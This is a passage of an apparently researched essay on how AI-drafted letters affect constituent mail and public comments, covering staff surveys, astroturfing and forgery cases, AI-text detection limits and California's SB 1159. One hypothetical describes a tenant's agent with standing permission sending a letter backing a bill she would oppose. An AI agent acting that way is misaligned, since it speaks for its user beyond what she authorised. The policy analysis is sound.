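The model gives both sides the same spread of feeling, the case where an office least needs to measure it. Suppose instead that the 10,000 supporters' feelings run evenly from 50 to 100. If a letter takes so much effort that only people with feelings above 95 write, supporters send 1,000 letters and opponents send 2,000, so a fifth of the people produce a third of the mail. If the threshold drops to 10, supporters send 10,000 and opponents send 36,000, which reduces the supporters' share to 22%. As letters take less effort,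 the mail becomes less like a count weighted by feeling and more like an opinion poll. This change is worst for small groups with a lot to lose, such as tenants in newer buildings.

Officials in the model also take the tally at face value. An aide who knew both costs could recover the true number of people on each side even in the lopsided case, because 9,000 letters at a cost of 10 imply 10,000 supporters, and 2,000 at a cost of 95 imply 40,000 opponents. The tally misleads only an aide who doesn't know the costs or can't tell which letters were written at which cost.

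People also write for reasons other than strength of feeling. Some write because a friend or an organisation asked them to. Others care a great deal but stay silent because they think nobody will read the letter, which lowers *p* in Downs's inequality. The model also leaves out the limits on staff time, and it only counts letters, when a letter can also contain a reason. If the tenant is the only person to point out how many homes the exemption covers, her point is equally useful to the committee whether it took her an evening or a minute.

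### How offices treat form letters

Advocacy groups have long made it easy to write to Congress by giving supporters a finished text and a button to send it. How congressional offices treat those messages is the closest evidence on how they might treat letters from AI agents.

*How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* reports a survey of congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies and advises congressional offices. Only 3% said that identical form letters sent by post would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, compared with 44% for individual letters. Half believed that constituents had not knowingly agreed to the identical messages sent in their names, and another quarter weren't sure. In a later survey by the foundation, 94% said that a constituent's visit would have some or a lot of influence, according to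 its *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), and 92% said the same of individual emails, according to a copy of the release at Justice Roundtable. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* cites a survey in which 70% of staff said that fewer than 50 personalised emails would be enough for their office to consider acting, while 16% said the same of form emails.

*Writing Your Representatives*, a sceptical review of this evidence, points out that these answers come from people whose job is to look attentive to voters. It adds that most of the staff surveyed still said form messages had some influence.

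In August 2016 Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in Congress and got answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. One question contained an experiment, which *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021) analyses in detail. It asked staff to imagine receiving letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether the wording was similar or different, and who had written them. Staff then rated on four-point scales how likely they were to mention the letters to the member, how much the letters would count in their advice, and how well the letters represented the constituency.

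Similar wording lowered staff's likelihood of mentioning the letters by 0.49 points and the weight they gave them in advice by 0.46. It made almost no difference (0.02 points) to how representative the letters seemed, though with so few respondents the experiment could have missed a modest effect. This pattern is what the costly-signal argument predicts. Staff seem to have taken similar wording as a sign that the writers had made little effort and so cared less about the issue, not that their views were unusual.

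The number of letters mattered up to a point. Going from 2 letters to 20 raised the likelihood of a mention by 0.92 points. Going from 20 to 200 raised it by another 0.44, though the evidence for this increase is weaker. The weight in advice rose between 2 and 20 letters, with no clear increase after that. If this pattern holds for larger numbers, an office that gets 9,000 letters for a bill and 2,000 against may give the difference less weight than the worked example suggests.

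In interviews for the same study, one chief of staff recalled answering an email from a constituent, who replied that they had never written. The constituent had signed a form message and forgotten. House offices receive mass mailings through a separate electronic channel, which makes those messages easy to set aside.

Agents remove a cue that staff use to judge how much effort a letter took. A form letter takes little effort and is easy to recognize, but an agent can write a different letter for each of 9,000 supporters, varying the opening and the order of arguments. At first, offices would probably give these letters the same weight they now give individual ones. Once staff realize that agents are writing them, they may discount individual letters in general, including those that people spent an evening on.

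An agent can produce other signs of effort just as easily. For example, it can find and cite a study in seconds. In MSUToday's *Ask the expert best practices to get legislator responses*, the political communication researcher Daniel Bergan describes an experiment in which local policymakers rated the writer of a hypothetical email about the minimum wage. They gave lower ratings to a writer who disagreed with them, but thought a writer who summarised and cited a study understood the issue better.

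### Whether cheap messages change votes

The surveys suggest that form messages have little effect, but two field experiments indicate otherwise. In the first, Bergan worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), he randomly assigned 120 state legislators to receive emails from the coalition's supporters or to serve as a control group. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. *Writing Your Representatives* puts the average at about three emails per legislator and says most were probably form letters.

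An effect that large from three emails is surprising. A simple comparison between two groups of 60 has a margin of error of up to 18 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. But a large effect is more plausible in New Hampshire, where a legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may hear from hardly any of them about a given bill.

A second experiment had a similar result. In 2011, a consulting firm rang constituents about a Michigan anti-bullying bill, read them a short description, and put those who agreed through to their legislator's office. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The effect did not detectably differ between targets of 22, 33 and 65 calls. The calls had an effect even though they took constituents very little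 effort, because the firm arranged them. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues.

*How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that the volume of messages had no effect on responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on responses to less prominent ones. Its explanation is that when messages are easy to send, legislators rely on whether they trust the source. The survey measured what legislators said about their responses, while Bergan recorded actual votes, so the experiments are better evidence on whether a few messages can matter. The survey and the Michigan experiment both suggest that sending more messages adds little.

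From the first few messages, a state legislator may learn that somebody in the district is watching the bill, which has little to do with how strongly the writers feel. The tenant's letter could show this however she produced it. The effort behind a letter becomes more informative when hundreds of people write and the office has to decide how seriously to take them.

### What staff believe their constituents want

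Representatives' offices don't have an accurate record of public opinion, so letters from agents shouldn't be compared with one. Offices seldom poll constituents on policy, but they log calls, emails and letters in databases and count them before votes. Over 80% of the staff in the 2016 survey called constituents' opinions or messages very or extremely important to their advice.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested how well this works by asking staff to estimate what share of constituents agreed with each of five policies, then comparing the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys. They found that 91% of staff underestimated support for background checks for gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic staffer underestimated local support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, while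 nearly every Republican overestimated it.

Staff who reported more contact with business and conservative groups tended to guess constituents' opinions less accurately, as did staff whose own views differed from their constituents'. In the letter experiment, staff considered letters from a large local company's employees more representative of the constituency than letters from people who called themselves constituents. These findings show that counting messages has not given senior staff a reliable picture of constituents' opinions, even on issues that Congress had recently voted on, though they don't prove that the mail caused the errors.

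### Mass comments on proposed rules

Agencies that take comments on proposed rules have to respond to significant points, so a comment matters to them for the fact or objection in it. Strength of feeling matters much less to them than it does to an elected representative.

The largest body of evidence concerns the US Environmental Protection Agency. *Lost in the flood* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 of the agency's rules between 2012 and 2017. The agency mentioned campaigns in its published responses, but at lower rates than other comments. An earlier working paper, *Lost in the Flood* (2019), concluded that the agency acknowledged campaigns to a limited extent but did not change its rules in response to them.

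The comments themselves may explain some of this. Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, gives their average length as 223 words, which leaves little room for technical evidence. *The Case Against Mass E-mails* examined an earlier campaign, by the activist group MoveOn, about the agency's 2004 mercury rule. It looked at the 1,000 longest emails that people had modified. Their extra effort showed that they cared, but only a tiny portion of the emails contained potentially relevant new information.

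The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, objects to dismissing comments because their wording is borrowed. Companies pay professionals to draft their comments, and nobody ignores them for that reason. The objection is sound and applies to agents too. If an agent asks a tenant what happened when her landlord refused a repair and puts her answer in a form the agency can use, the comment is better evidence than a page she struggled to write alone. But an agent that rewords the same three arguments for 10,000 people only varies the wording of a form letter.

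### Who writes, and who finds it easy

Writing to a representative is harder for some people than for others, but the costly-signal argument treats it as equally hard for everyone. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, his 2025 testimony to Congress, the political scientist Michael Neblo reports a survey of 1,001 US adults conducted between August and October 2025. About 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Neblo thinks the true rate is nearer one in seven, because people who answer such surveys are more engaged than average and people overstate their civic activity. Reported rates have changed little. Lucy Page, an economist at MIT, cites a 2018 survey in which 23% said they had contacted a politician at any level of government in the past year.

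People with college degrees were more likely to say they had made contact. Among those who had not made contact, more than 47% considered it too difficult or time-consuming. So a letter reflects free time, schooling and confidence as well as strength of feeling. An office that treats it as a measure of feeling alone will underestimate how strongly people with less time, schooling or confidence feel.

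The model can represent this with two groups of 10,000 people who care equally about the rent bill, with feelings spread evenly from 0 to 100. Writing takes less effort for office workers, who draft documents all day, so they write if their feelings exceed 80. Warehouse workers on shifts write only if theirs exceed 95. The office workers send 2,000 letters and the warehouse workers send 500, so an aide would conclude that the office workers care far more. If agents lower the threshold to 10 for everyone, each group sends 9,000 letters and the bias disappears. But if only the office workers use agents, they send 9,000 letters while the warehouse workers still send 500, and the ratio rises from four to one to eighteen to one.

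Making letters easier to write can therefore make the signal fairer, provided that agents reach the people who found writing hard. The tenant might be one of them. Another is the constituent whom Wilson (2025) describes in testimony for the same hearing, who is intimidated by the thought of calling a representative but could submit an opinion through a chatbot. For people like these, the difficulty of writing mostly reflected a disadvantage, and removing it serves the democratic function.

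Doubts about representatives, as well as the effort of writing, keep people silent. In Neblo's survey, more than 40% of those who had not made contact believed that members don't care about their concerns, and about 35% thought members wouldn't change their minds. Having an agent write the letter doesn't address either belief, and a canned reply might well confirm both.

Offices can also undo the gain by shifting their attention to other kinds of contact. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* reports that they already give more weight to contact that takes more resources, such as a visit or a question at a town hall, which affluent and well-organised constituents find easiest. When few people write about an issue, staff phone organised groups for their views. If letters stop showing how much people care, offices will probably rely more on visits and on calling interest groups, and a warehouse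 worker would find it harder to be heard even though writing had become easier. In Mansbridge's terms this would be displacement, because a more equal channel would lose influence to less equal ones.

### What AI help does to the reader's impression

An agent changes how the writer of a letter comes across, as well as how much effort the letter takes. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured this with 1,501 British adults in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Each participant wrote a paragraph on each of three political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph from the person's numerical rating, their bullet points or their full text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

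With AI help, writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme (by 4.5). They also seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. Perceived confidence rose most, by 18.3 points, for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed relatively unconfident, compared with 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident.

This damages the signal in a way the worked example doesn't capture. A lukewarm supporter's letter becomes easier to send and reads as if the writer cared more. The same change in the prose also hides how long ago the warehouse worker left school, which may protect him from a reader's prejudice. When the researchers selected AI paragraphs that exaggerated people's positions less, the writers also came across as less clear and confident, and fewer of them preferred the AI version to their own.

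The distortion was smaller when people gave the model more to work with. Readers rated 20 qualities on a 100-point scale. The average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a number showing agreement, and 4.8 points when it rewrote the person's own paragraph. Assisted delegation should therefore preserve more of what a letter shows about its writer.

People's approval of the AI text was a weak safeguard. They edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. In a follow-up study, warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change either figure. All the participants were British, the models date from 2025, and the readers were members of the public. An aide who reads mail every day might be harder to impress, or might have learned to value the qualities that AI adds.

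### When the recipient knows that AI helped

Readers who know that AI helped write a letter might discount it, but the available experiments tested labels on articles and policy arguments rather than on letters. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) asked people how far they agreed with a policy proposal, then showed them a message about it. Some were told that an AI model wrote the message, and others that a human expert did. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that readers considered policy articles less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, but the labels had limited other effects.

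These results don't settle how a label would affect a constituent's letter. An argument about rent control is as strong as its reasons, whoever wrote it, so a reader can sensibly ignore the label when judging the argument. But the label matters to an aide who wants to know how much the tenant cares, because it bears directly on how much trouble she took and could remove most of the evidence of her commitment.

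There seems to be no published experiment on how legislative staff weigh letters that openly declare AI help. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, planned a related survey experiment on whether people who learn that AI can draft emails to legislators come to think their own messages count for less. They cite earlier work in which legislators largely failed to tell AI-written messages from human ones. If the public comes to expect offices to discount every email, people who would have written their own may stop writing.

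Without direct evidence, the best guide is how officials treat other features of a message. In an experiment that Bergan describes, policymakers rated hypothetical constituents who disagreed with them as less knowledgeable. *Disagreement driven disengagement* (Schiff, 2026) reports some evidence that local policymakers are more willing to respond through a channel when they think their own supporters use it. An office could likewise overlook disclosed AI help in a friendly letter but cite it as a reason to set aside a hostile one.

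The usefulness of a disclosure would also depend heavily on what it said. "Written with AI" could describe a letter from a tenant who dictated three reasons and her sister's story, or one from a tenant who sent the draft without opening it. An aide who could tell these cases apart would know a good deal about each writer, but the label alone doesn't distinguish them.

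## Astroturfing, impersonation and assisted speech

Even when a tenant's letter is labeled "written with AI", the aide can't tell from the label whether the tenant exists or knows about the letter. She may have agreed to send it without having an opinion on the rent bill, or a landlords' association may have written it and paid a firm to collect her name. Reporters and legislators tend to call all such deceptions "fake comments" and, more recently, "AI-generated comments", though people practiced all of them before language models existed, and many letters that AI did write involve no deception.

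### Four questions about a message

Four questions separate the cases.

- Existence: is there a real person behind the name?
- Consent: did that person agree to send this message to this recipient?
- Opinion: does the person hold the view in the message, having given it at least some thought?
- Sponsorship: who organised and paid for the message, and can the recipient tell?

| Kind of message | Existence | Consent | Opinion | Sponsorship |
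|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment under an invented name | No | No | No | Usually hidden |
| Comment under a stolen name | Yes | No | Unknown | Usually hidden |
| Recruited form letter | Yes | Yes | Varies | Open |
| Letter with an undisclosed sponsor | Yes | Yes | Varies | Hidden |
| Constituent's own letter, drafted by an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No outside sponsor |

A comment is forged if the person named as its author does not exist or did not consent to it. In astroturfing, the organiser hides their sponsorship to make a campaign look spontaneous. The two often occur together, but an organiser can astroturf with real, willing letter-writers, and a forger can work alone without a sponsor.

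None of the four questions is about software. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, made a similar distinction in 2021 when it treated mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments as three separate problems.

Each question also needs different evidence. An address file can show that someone of that name lives in the district. Only that person can confirm that she consented, and the aide would have to talk to her to learn whether she has a view. Sponsorship usually shows up in contracts and bank records, which the aide has no power to demand.

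Forgery, borrowed opinions and hidden sponsorship differ in seriousness. Forgery misleads the official and wrongs the person named, because a stranger has spoken in her place. Borrowed opinions are much more ordinary. A union member who signs her union's letter because she trusts the union is relying on a cue, as most voters do. Hidden sponsorship does more damage than a borrowed opinion, because readers can't allow for a gas company's interest in a letter if they don't know the company paid for it.

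### Hard cases

A comment filed under a false name can still come from a real person. California's open-meeting law for local government lets people comment under an alias, as the group Oakland Privacy points out in a letter quoted in *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation. A tenant who fears her landlord has good reason to use one. But if she files the same comment again under twenty other names, the extra comments represent no additional people.

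Suppose a tenants' union emails its members a link, and a tenant clicks "send my letter" without opening the letter. She is a real person who agreed to send something, but whether she agreed to this letter depends on what the union told her beside the button. If the page read "Tell your representative to remove the exemption for newer buildings", she knew the recipient, the subject and the position, so her consent covers a letter that argues for removal. If it read "Stand up for tenants", the union could have put almost anything under her name. A representative's office can reasonably treat clicks on the more specific request as petition signatures, which show how many people would put their names to a position but very little about their reasons.

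A constituent's consent to send a letter doesn't make it true. If a letter she sent without reading describes an eviction that never happened, a committee now has false testimony from a real constituent. A drafting agent can introduce a detail like that as easily as a campaign can.

Standing permission to send letters is harder to judge. In January the tenant tells her agent to write to her representative whenever a housing bill comes up. In March the agent writes in support of a bill to speed up building permits. She has never heard of the bill, and she would have opposed it because a developer wants to put a tower next to her home. She authorised letters about housing, so nobody has forged anything, but the letter states a position she doesn't hold.

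A sensible test is whether she could have predicted roughly what the letter would argue. She could if she had told the agent to "oppose any bill that lengthens the exemption", but not if she had only told it to "write about housing". The agent could also show her each letter a day before sending it. This would help if she reads such notices, but if she doesn't, her silence would be little evidence that she approves.

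It also matters who has permission to write in a person's name. The tenant's own agent may misjudge her, but it sends only her letters. If 50,000 people give that permission to an advocacy firm, the firm chooses the arguments in all 50,000 letters, and a signatory might learn of her letter only when a representative replies. The representative would be hearing the opinion of one firm, which could have sent it under its own name.

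### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. In 2021 the New York attorney general's office reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). The fake comments came from three main sources.

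| Who submitted them | Number | Position | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms hired for a broadband industry campaign | Over 8.5 million | For repeal | Mostly real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old student in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented |
| Unidentified | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal | Many with addresses outside the US |

A group called Broadband for America ran the industry campaign and spent $4.2 million on it, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. According to internal documents that the attorney general's office obtained, the organisers wanted to give the commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. They worked through lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. These firms were supposed to recruit real supporters, but they copied names and addresses they already had and reported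 that the people had agreed.

BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* traces one chain of contractors. The industry group hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small Californian advertising firm. The advertising firm reported that its online advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to lend their names, but none of them had agreed to do so. The firm had copied about 1.4 million of the names from hacked records posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for a different proceeding a year earlier. It had also made up all or nearly all of its consent records in at least three other campaigns.

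With so many layers, each company could say it had trusted the one below. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so it concluded that they had not broken New York law. It did criticise the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's involvement. Three lead generators agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. In 2023 the office reached settlements worth $615,000 with three more firms, including LCX, which BuzzFeed News had identified as the advertising firm in the chain.

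None of this required a language model. The student used a simple program to submit comments under made-up names. The data scientist Jeff Kao found in 2017 that someone had produced about 1.3 million comments for repeal by swapping synonyms into one template, so even the varied wording people now associate with AI was possible without it.

Forged comments also don't show what real people think, even those on the forger's side. In 2018, Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, examined about 800,000 comments that were neither form letters nor duplicates and found that 99.7% opposed the repeal. The student had invented 7.7 million supporters for a position that nearly all the individually written comments already supported. The commission still repealed the rules. The forgeries probably didn't cause the repeal, since Pai had proposed it before most of the comments arrived, but they made the number of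 comments useless as a guide to public opinion.

When the attorney general's findings came out, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI would allow forgers to produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. They were right that varied text removes one clue. But much of the strongest evidence in 2017 came from company documents and from matching names to a stolen database, and both would work equally well against AI-written letters.

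### The Southern California air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, its staff proposed rules to move sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. The rules would have set manufacturers targets for electric models, rising from 30% of sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged them a fee on each gas appliance. The agency estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. On 6 June 2025 its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

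Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails against the proposal, compared with a handful for an ordinary agenda item. The following February, the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. GovTech republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

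Klink said the agency had done a poor job of telling millions of people what the rules would cost them. He said he used CiviClick to inform residents and "to make it easy for them to voice their concerns". He described the emails as one part of a campaign in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, it got about one message for every 25 people it contacted, a rate that a real recruitment drive could plausibly achieve.

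The agency's staff had doubts about the messages. Several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names, though that could happen innocently on a platform that sends mail for its users. One message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff then contacted 172 of the people named. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

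Three denials are good grounds for an investigation but almost no basis for estimating how many of the 20,000 messages were forged. If all 167 people who didn't answer had sent their messages, then 3 of the 172, or under 2%, had not. If none of the 167 had, the figure would be 170, or 99%. Even if the five who answered were a random sample of everyone named, the true share could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%. They were not a random sample, because people chose whether to answer. Someone alarmed by a letter they never wrote may be more likely to respond, or may take the query for a scam and ignore it. Some of those who denied sending a message may have agreed to it and forgotten, like the constituent who denied writing to a congressional office. The agency drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

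No one has shown that AI wrote the messages, either. Clevinger confirmed to Takemura that CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages but denied using them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, said he was highly skeptical of that denial. But by June 2026 a coalition of Californian local governments was telling the state legislature that the consultant had used AI to generate the emails, and that "many" of the people whom staff contacted had been unaware of them, although the actual number was three.

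The effect on the vote is uncertain as well. People inside the agency told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored article and had a reason to exaggerate. The board was also under a lot of other pressure. The gas utility SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors and councils to object. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023, and weeks before the vote the region's US attorney threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. For the rules to pass, two of the seven opponents would have had to vote for them, and nobody can say whether they would have done so without the emails.

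The public knows least about who paid for the emails. Klink, who didn't answer the paper's questions about this, is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns SoCalGas. The connection is a reason to ask whether the utility was involved, but it isn't evidence that the utility paid. An investigator with a subpoena could quickly find out who did, and could settle the question of consent by checking whether CiviClick has records of people agreeing.

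Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys for such an investigation, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal inquiry had begun when Takemura's article appeared that March. The board sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date to reconsider them.

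### The Bay Area and Ohio

The officials' request also covered an email campaign against the San Francisco Bay Area air district's rules, which would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Speak4, another firm that advertises AI features, ran the campaign. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the messages bearing their names. These denials outnumber the South Coast replies, which makes them stronger evidence in that respect, but the newspaper was looking for forgeries, so its findings can't show what share of the messages were forged either.

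Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 letters came from a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Lobbying disclosures show that Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council wouldn't say what the money was for. Takemura dates the Speak4 emails to 2025, so the donation may be unrelated to them. In spring 2026, district staff recommended that the board delay the rule by a year.

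In Ohio, the suspect comments opposed a solar farm. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* that Doug Herling, a vice president of the company that wanted to build it, found at least 34 public comments from people who had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. Herling had an interest in the result, but a review by Kowalski's news outlet, Canary Media, also found dozens of suspect comments. The state's Power Siting Board refused the permit in March 2026. It acknowledged the problem but held that local opposition was substantial regardless (Kowalski, *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*).

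The board had grounds for its decision, because every local government in the area opposed the project. The last came out against it after one township trustee changed sides, which also led the board's staff to reverse their recommendation. But the board also cited "strong, united opposition" among residents. By the developer's count, nearly half the comments from nearby towns were in favour once duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable ones were removed. Forged comments probably didn't decide the case, but they helped make a divided community look united.

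Ohio had a similar problem in 2023, when more than 150 people's names reportedly appeared without permission on comments in favour of drilling under state parks, according to Kowalski's *'Falsified' public comments loom over Ohio state parks drilling decisions*. The Allegheny Front reported that newspapers traced more than 1,000 of the pro-drilling comments to the Consumer Energy Alliance and that the state attorney general assigned investigators. Still, regulators had done little to stop the practice by August 2026, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*.

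### Detecting AI-written text

Two early experiments showed that officials were unlikely to notice AI text by reading it. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, trained GPT-2 on old public comments and used it to write new ones about a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted 1,001 AI comments through the federal website, 55% of the 1,810 comments on the proposal, then identified them to the agency and withdrew them. People recruited online did no better than chance when he asked them to tell AI comments from human ones.

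In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. GPT-3 wrote some of the emails and students wrote the others. Legislators answered the AI emails only about two percentage points less often. Replies don't show whether legislators thought a person had written the email, since some offices answer everything and others almost nothing. Still, the difference was small, and current models write far better than GPT-3.

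Early software for detecting AI-written text was unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on essays by people learning English, which the detectors wrongly labelled as AI-written 61% of the time on average. An office that relied on such a tool to screen letters would have rejected some from the immigrants who find writing in English hardest.

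Later detectors are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several in 2025 and found that the best commercial one, Pangram, made almost no errors, even on very short passages and on AI text that other software had disguised. Some people can also identify AI text reliably. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, five people who often used AI for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both tests, so a detector's accuracy today depends on how well its makers have kept up with them.

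Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues proved in 2023 that detecting AI text also has a theoretical limit. The limit depends on *d*, the statistical distance between AI text and human text, which runs from 0 when the two are indistinguishable to 1 when they never overlap. A detector's chance of ranking a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one can't exceed 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2. If *d* is 0.2, even the best possible detector would rank the two correctly at most 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

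Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit matters less when a detector can examine many texts from the same source. A batch of 9,000 letters from one campaign should therefore be easier to recognise as AI-generated than a single letter. But if 9,000 tenants each asked the same company's assistant for help, their letters would probably resemble one another too. A similar style can therefore show that the same model wrote the letters without showing that one organiser was behind them.

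Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether the people named on letters had consented to them. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters. Constituents used AI agents to draft 600 of them, approved the text and meant what it said. Another 300 constituents typed their own. A lobbyist copied the last 100 from an old template written by a person and signed them with stolen names. The detector would flag the 600 honest letters drafted by agents and pass all 100 forgeries. To find the forgeries, the office would have to ask the people named whether they had agreed to the letters, or require them to confirm a message before counting it.

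### Laws against false attribution

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1159, which Oakland Privacy had opposed. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, sent it information or appeared before it. AI systems don't count as "persons" under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". The law will probably take effect on 1 January 2027.

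This sets roughly the right limit. It prohibits speaking for people who don't exist or haven't consented, and still allows honest drafting with AI. The Assembly committee added both the ban on false representation and the protection for personal use. An earlier version only excluded AI from the definition of a person, and the committee's analysts were unsure what that would achieve, since no agency was treating AI systems as people.

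The ban has gaps, however. It applies only to forgers who use AI, so it wouldn't have covered the broadband campaign's copied names. If Clevinger's denial is true, it wouldn't have covered the South Coast emails either, even if they were all forged. The word "knowingly" could protect a sponsor who hires a contractor and doesn't ask how it finds supporters. The act states no penalty for breaking the ban, and it doesn't require anyone to disclose who paid for a campaign.

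Older laws cover some of these cases. California already makes it an offence to impersonate someone and do certain things in that person's name, with or without AI, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of another bill. The state's bot law is less useful here. It forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, so it does not cover comments to an air board.

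Opponents of SB 1159 also worried about how officials would decide whether a message came from AI. The First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, warned that an agency might interrogate members of the public, or declare that a person was an AI and ignore her request. The final law lets agencies use the checking tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. But according to the committee's description, those tools check audio, images and video, so they would not help with an email. An official who suspects a written comment would have to use a commercial detector or guess, and either could count against a tenant who used her agent as the law allows.

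The act allows "ordinary participation" but doesn't define it, so it's unclear how many letters the tenant's agent could send under her standing permission. One a month would surely qualify. If the agent commented on every housing proposal in the state, it might send forty a month, each accurate and within her instructions. Neblo estimates that about six in seven Americans don't contact their member of Congress even once in a year, so an agency could fairly call forty letters a month extraordinary, even though a real person agreed to them.

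## More messages than an office can read

An aide can cope with forty truthful letters a month from one tenant's agent. If 5,000 tenants let their agents do the same, the office would get 200,000 letters a month. It couldn't read them all, even if every letter came from a real constituent who agreed to send it and held the view it expressed.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, call this agentic flooding. By their definition, it occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public body, and the surge substantially strains that body. This excludes surges that the office can absorb and surges with other causes, such as a television report.

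Flooding can be quantitative, with more requests arriving, or qualitative, with each request getting longer or more complex. It is quantitative if 3,000 tenants who would otherwise have stayed silent each send a housing agency one page. It is qualitative if the 50 people who always comment now send eighty pages each, with case law, which would give the agency 4,000 pages to read instead of 3,000. A limit of one comment per person would not stop the eighty-page comments.

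### Eighty-four possible cases

Schmitz and colleagues looked for signs of flooding in 13 areas of government across 12 countries. Google's Gemini models searched the web for candidate services, gathered evidence on each and recommended which to keep, and a person reviewed the results. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 in 11 jurisdictions met three conditions: AI could plausibly reduce the effort of using the service, demand had changed in a way consistent with this, and officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

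Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of cases, people used a model to draft text with little effort and handled the rest of the process themselves. The team found no sign of agents working through government websites on their own, so the flooding so far comes almost entirely from people who delegate only the drafting.

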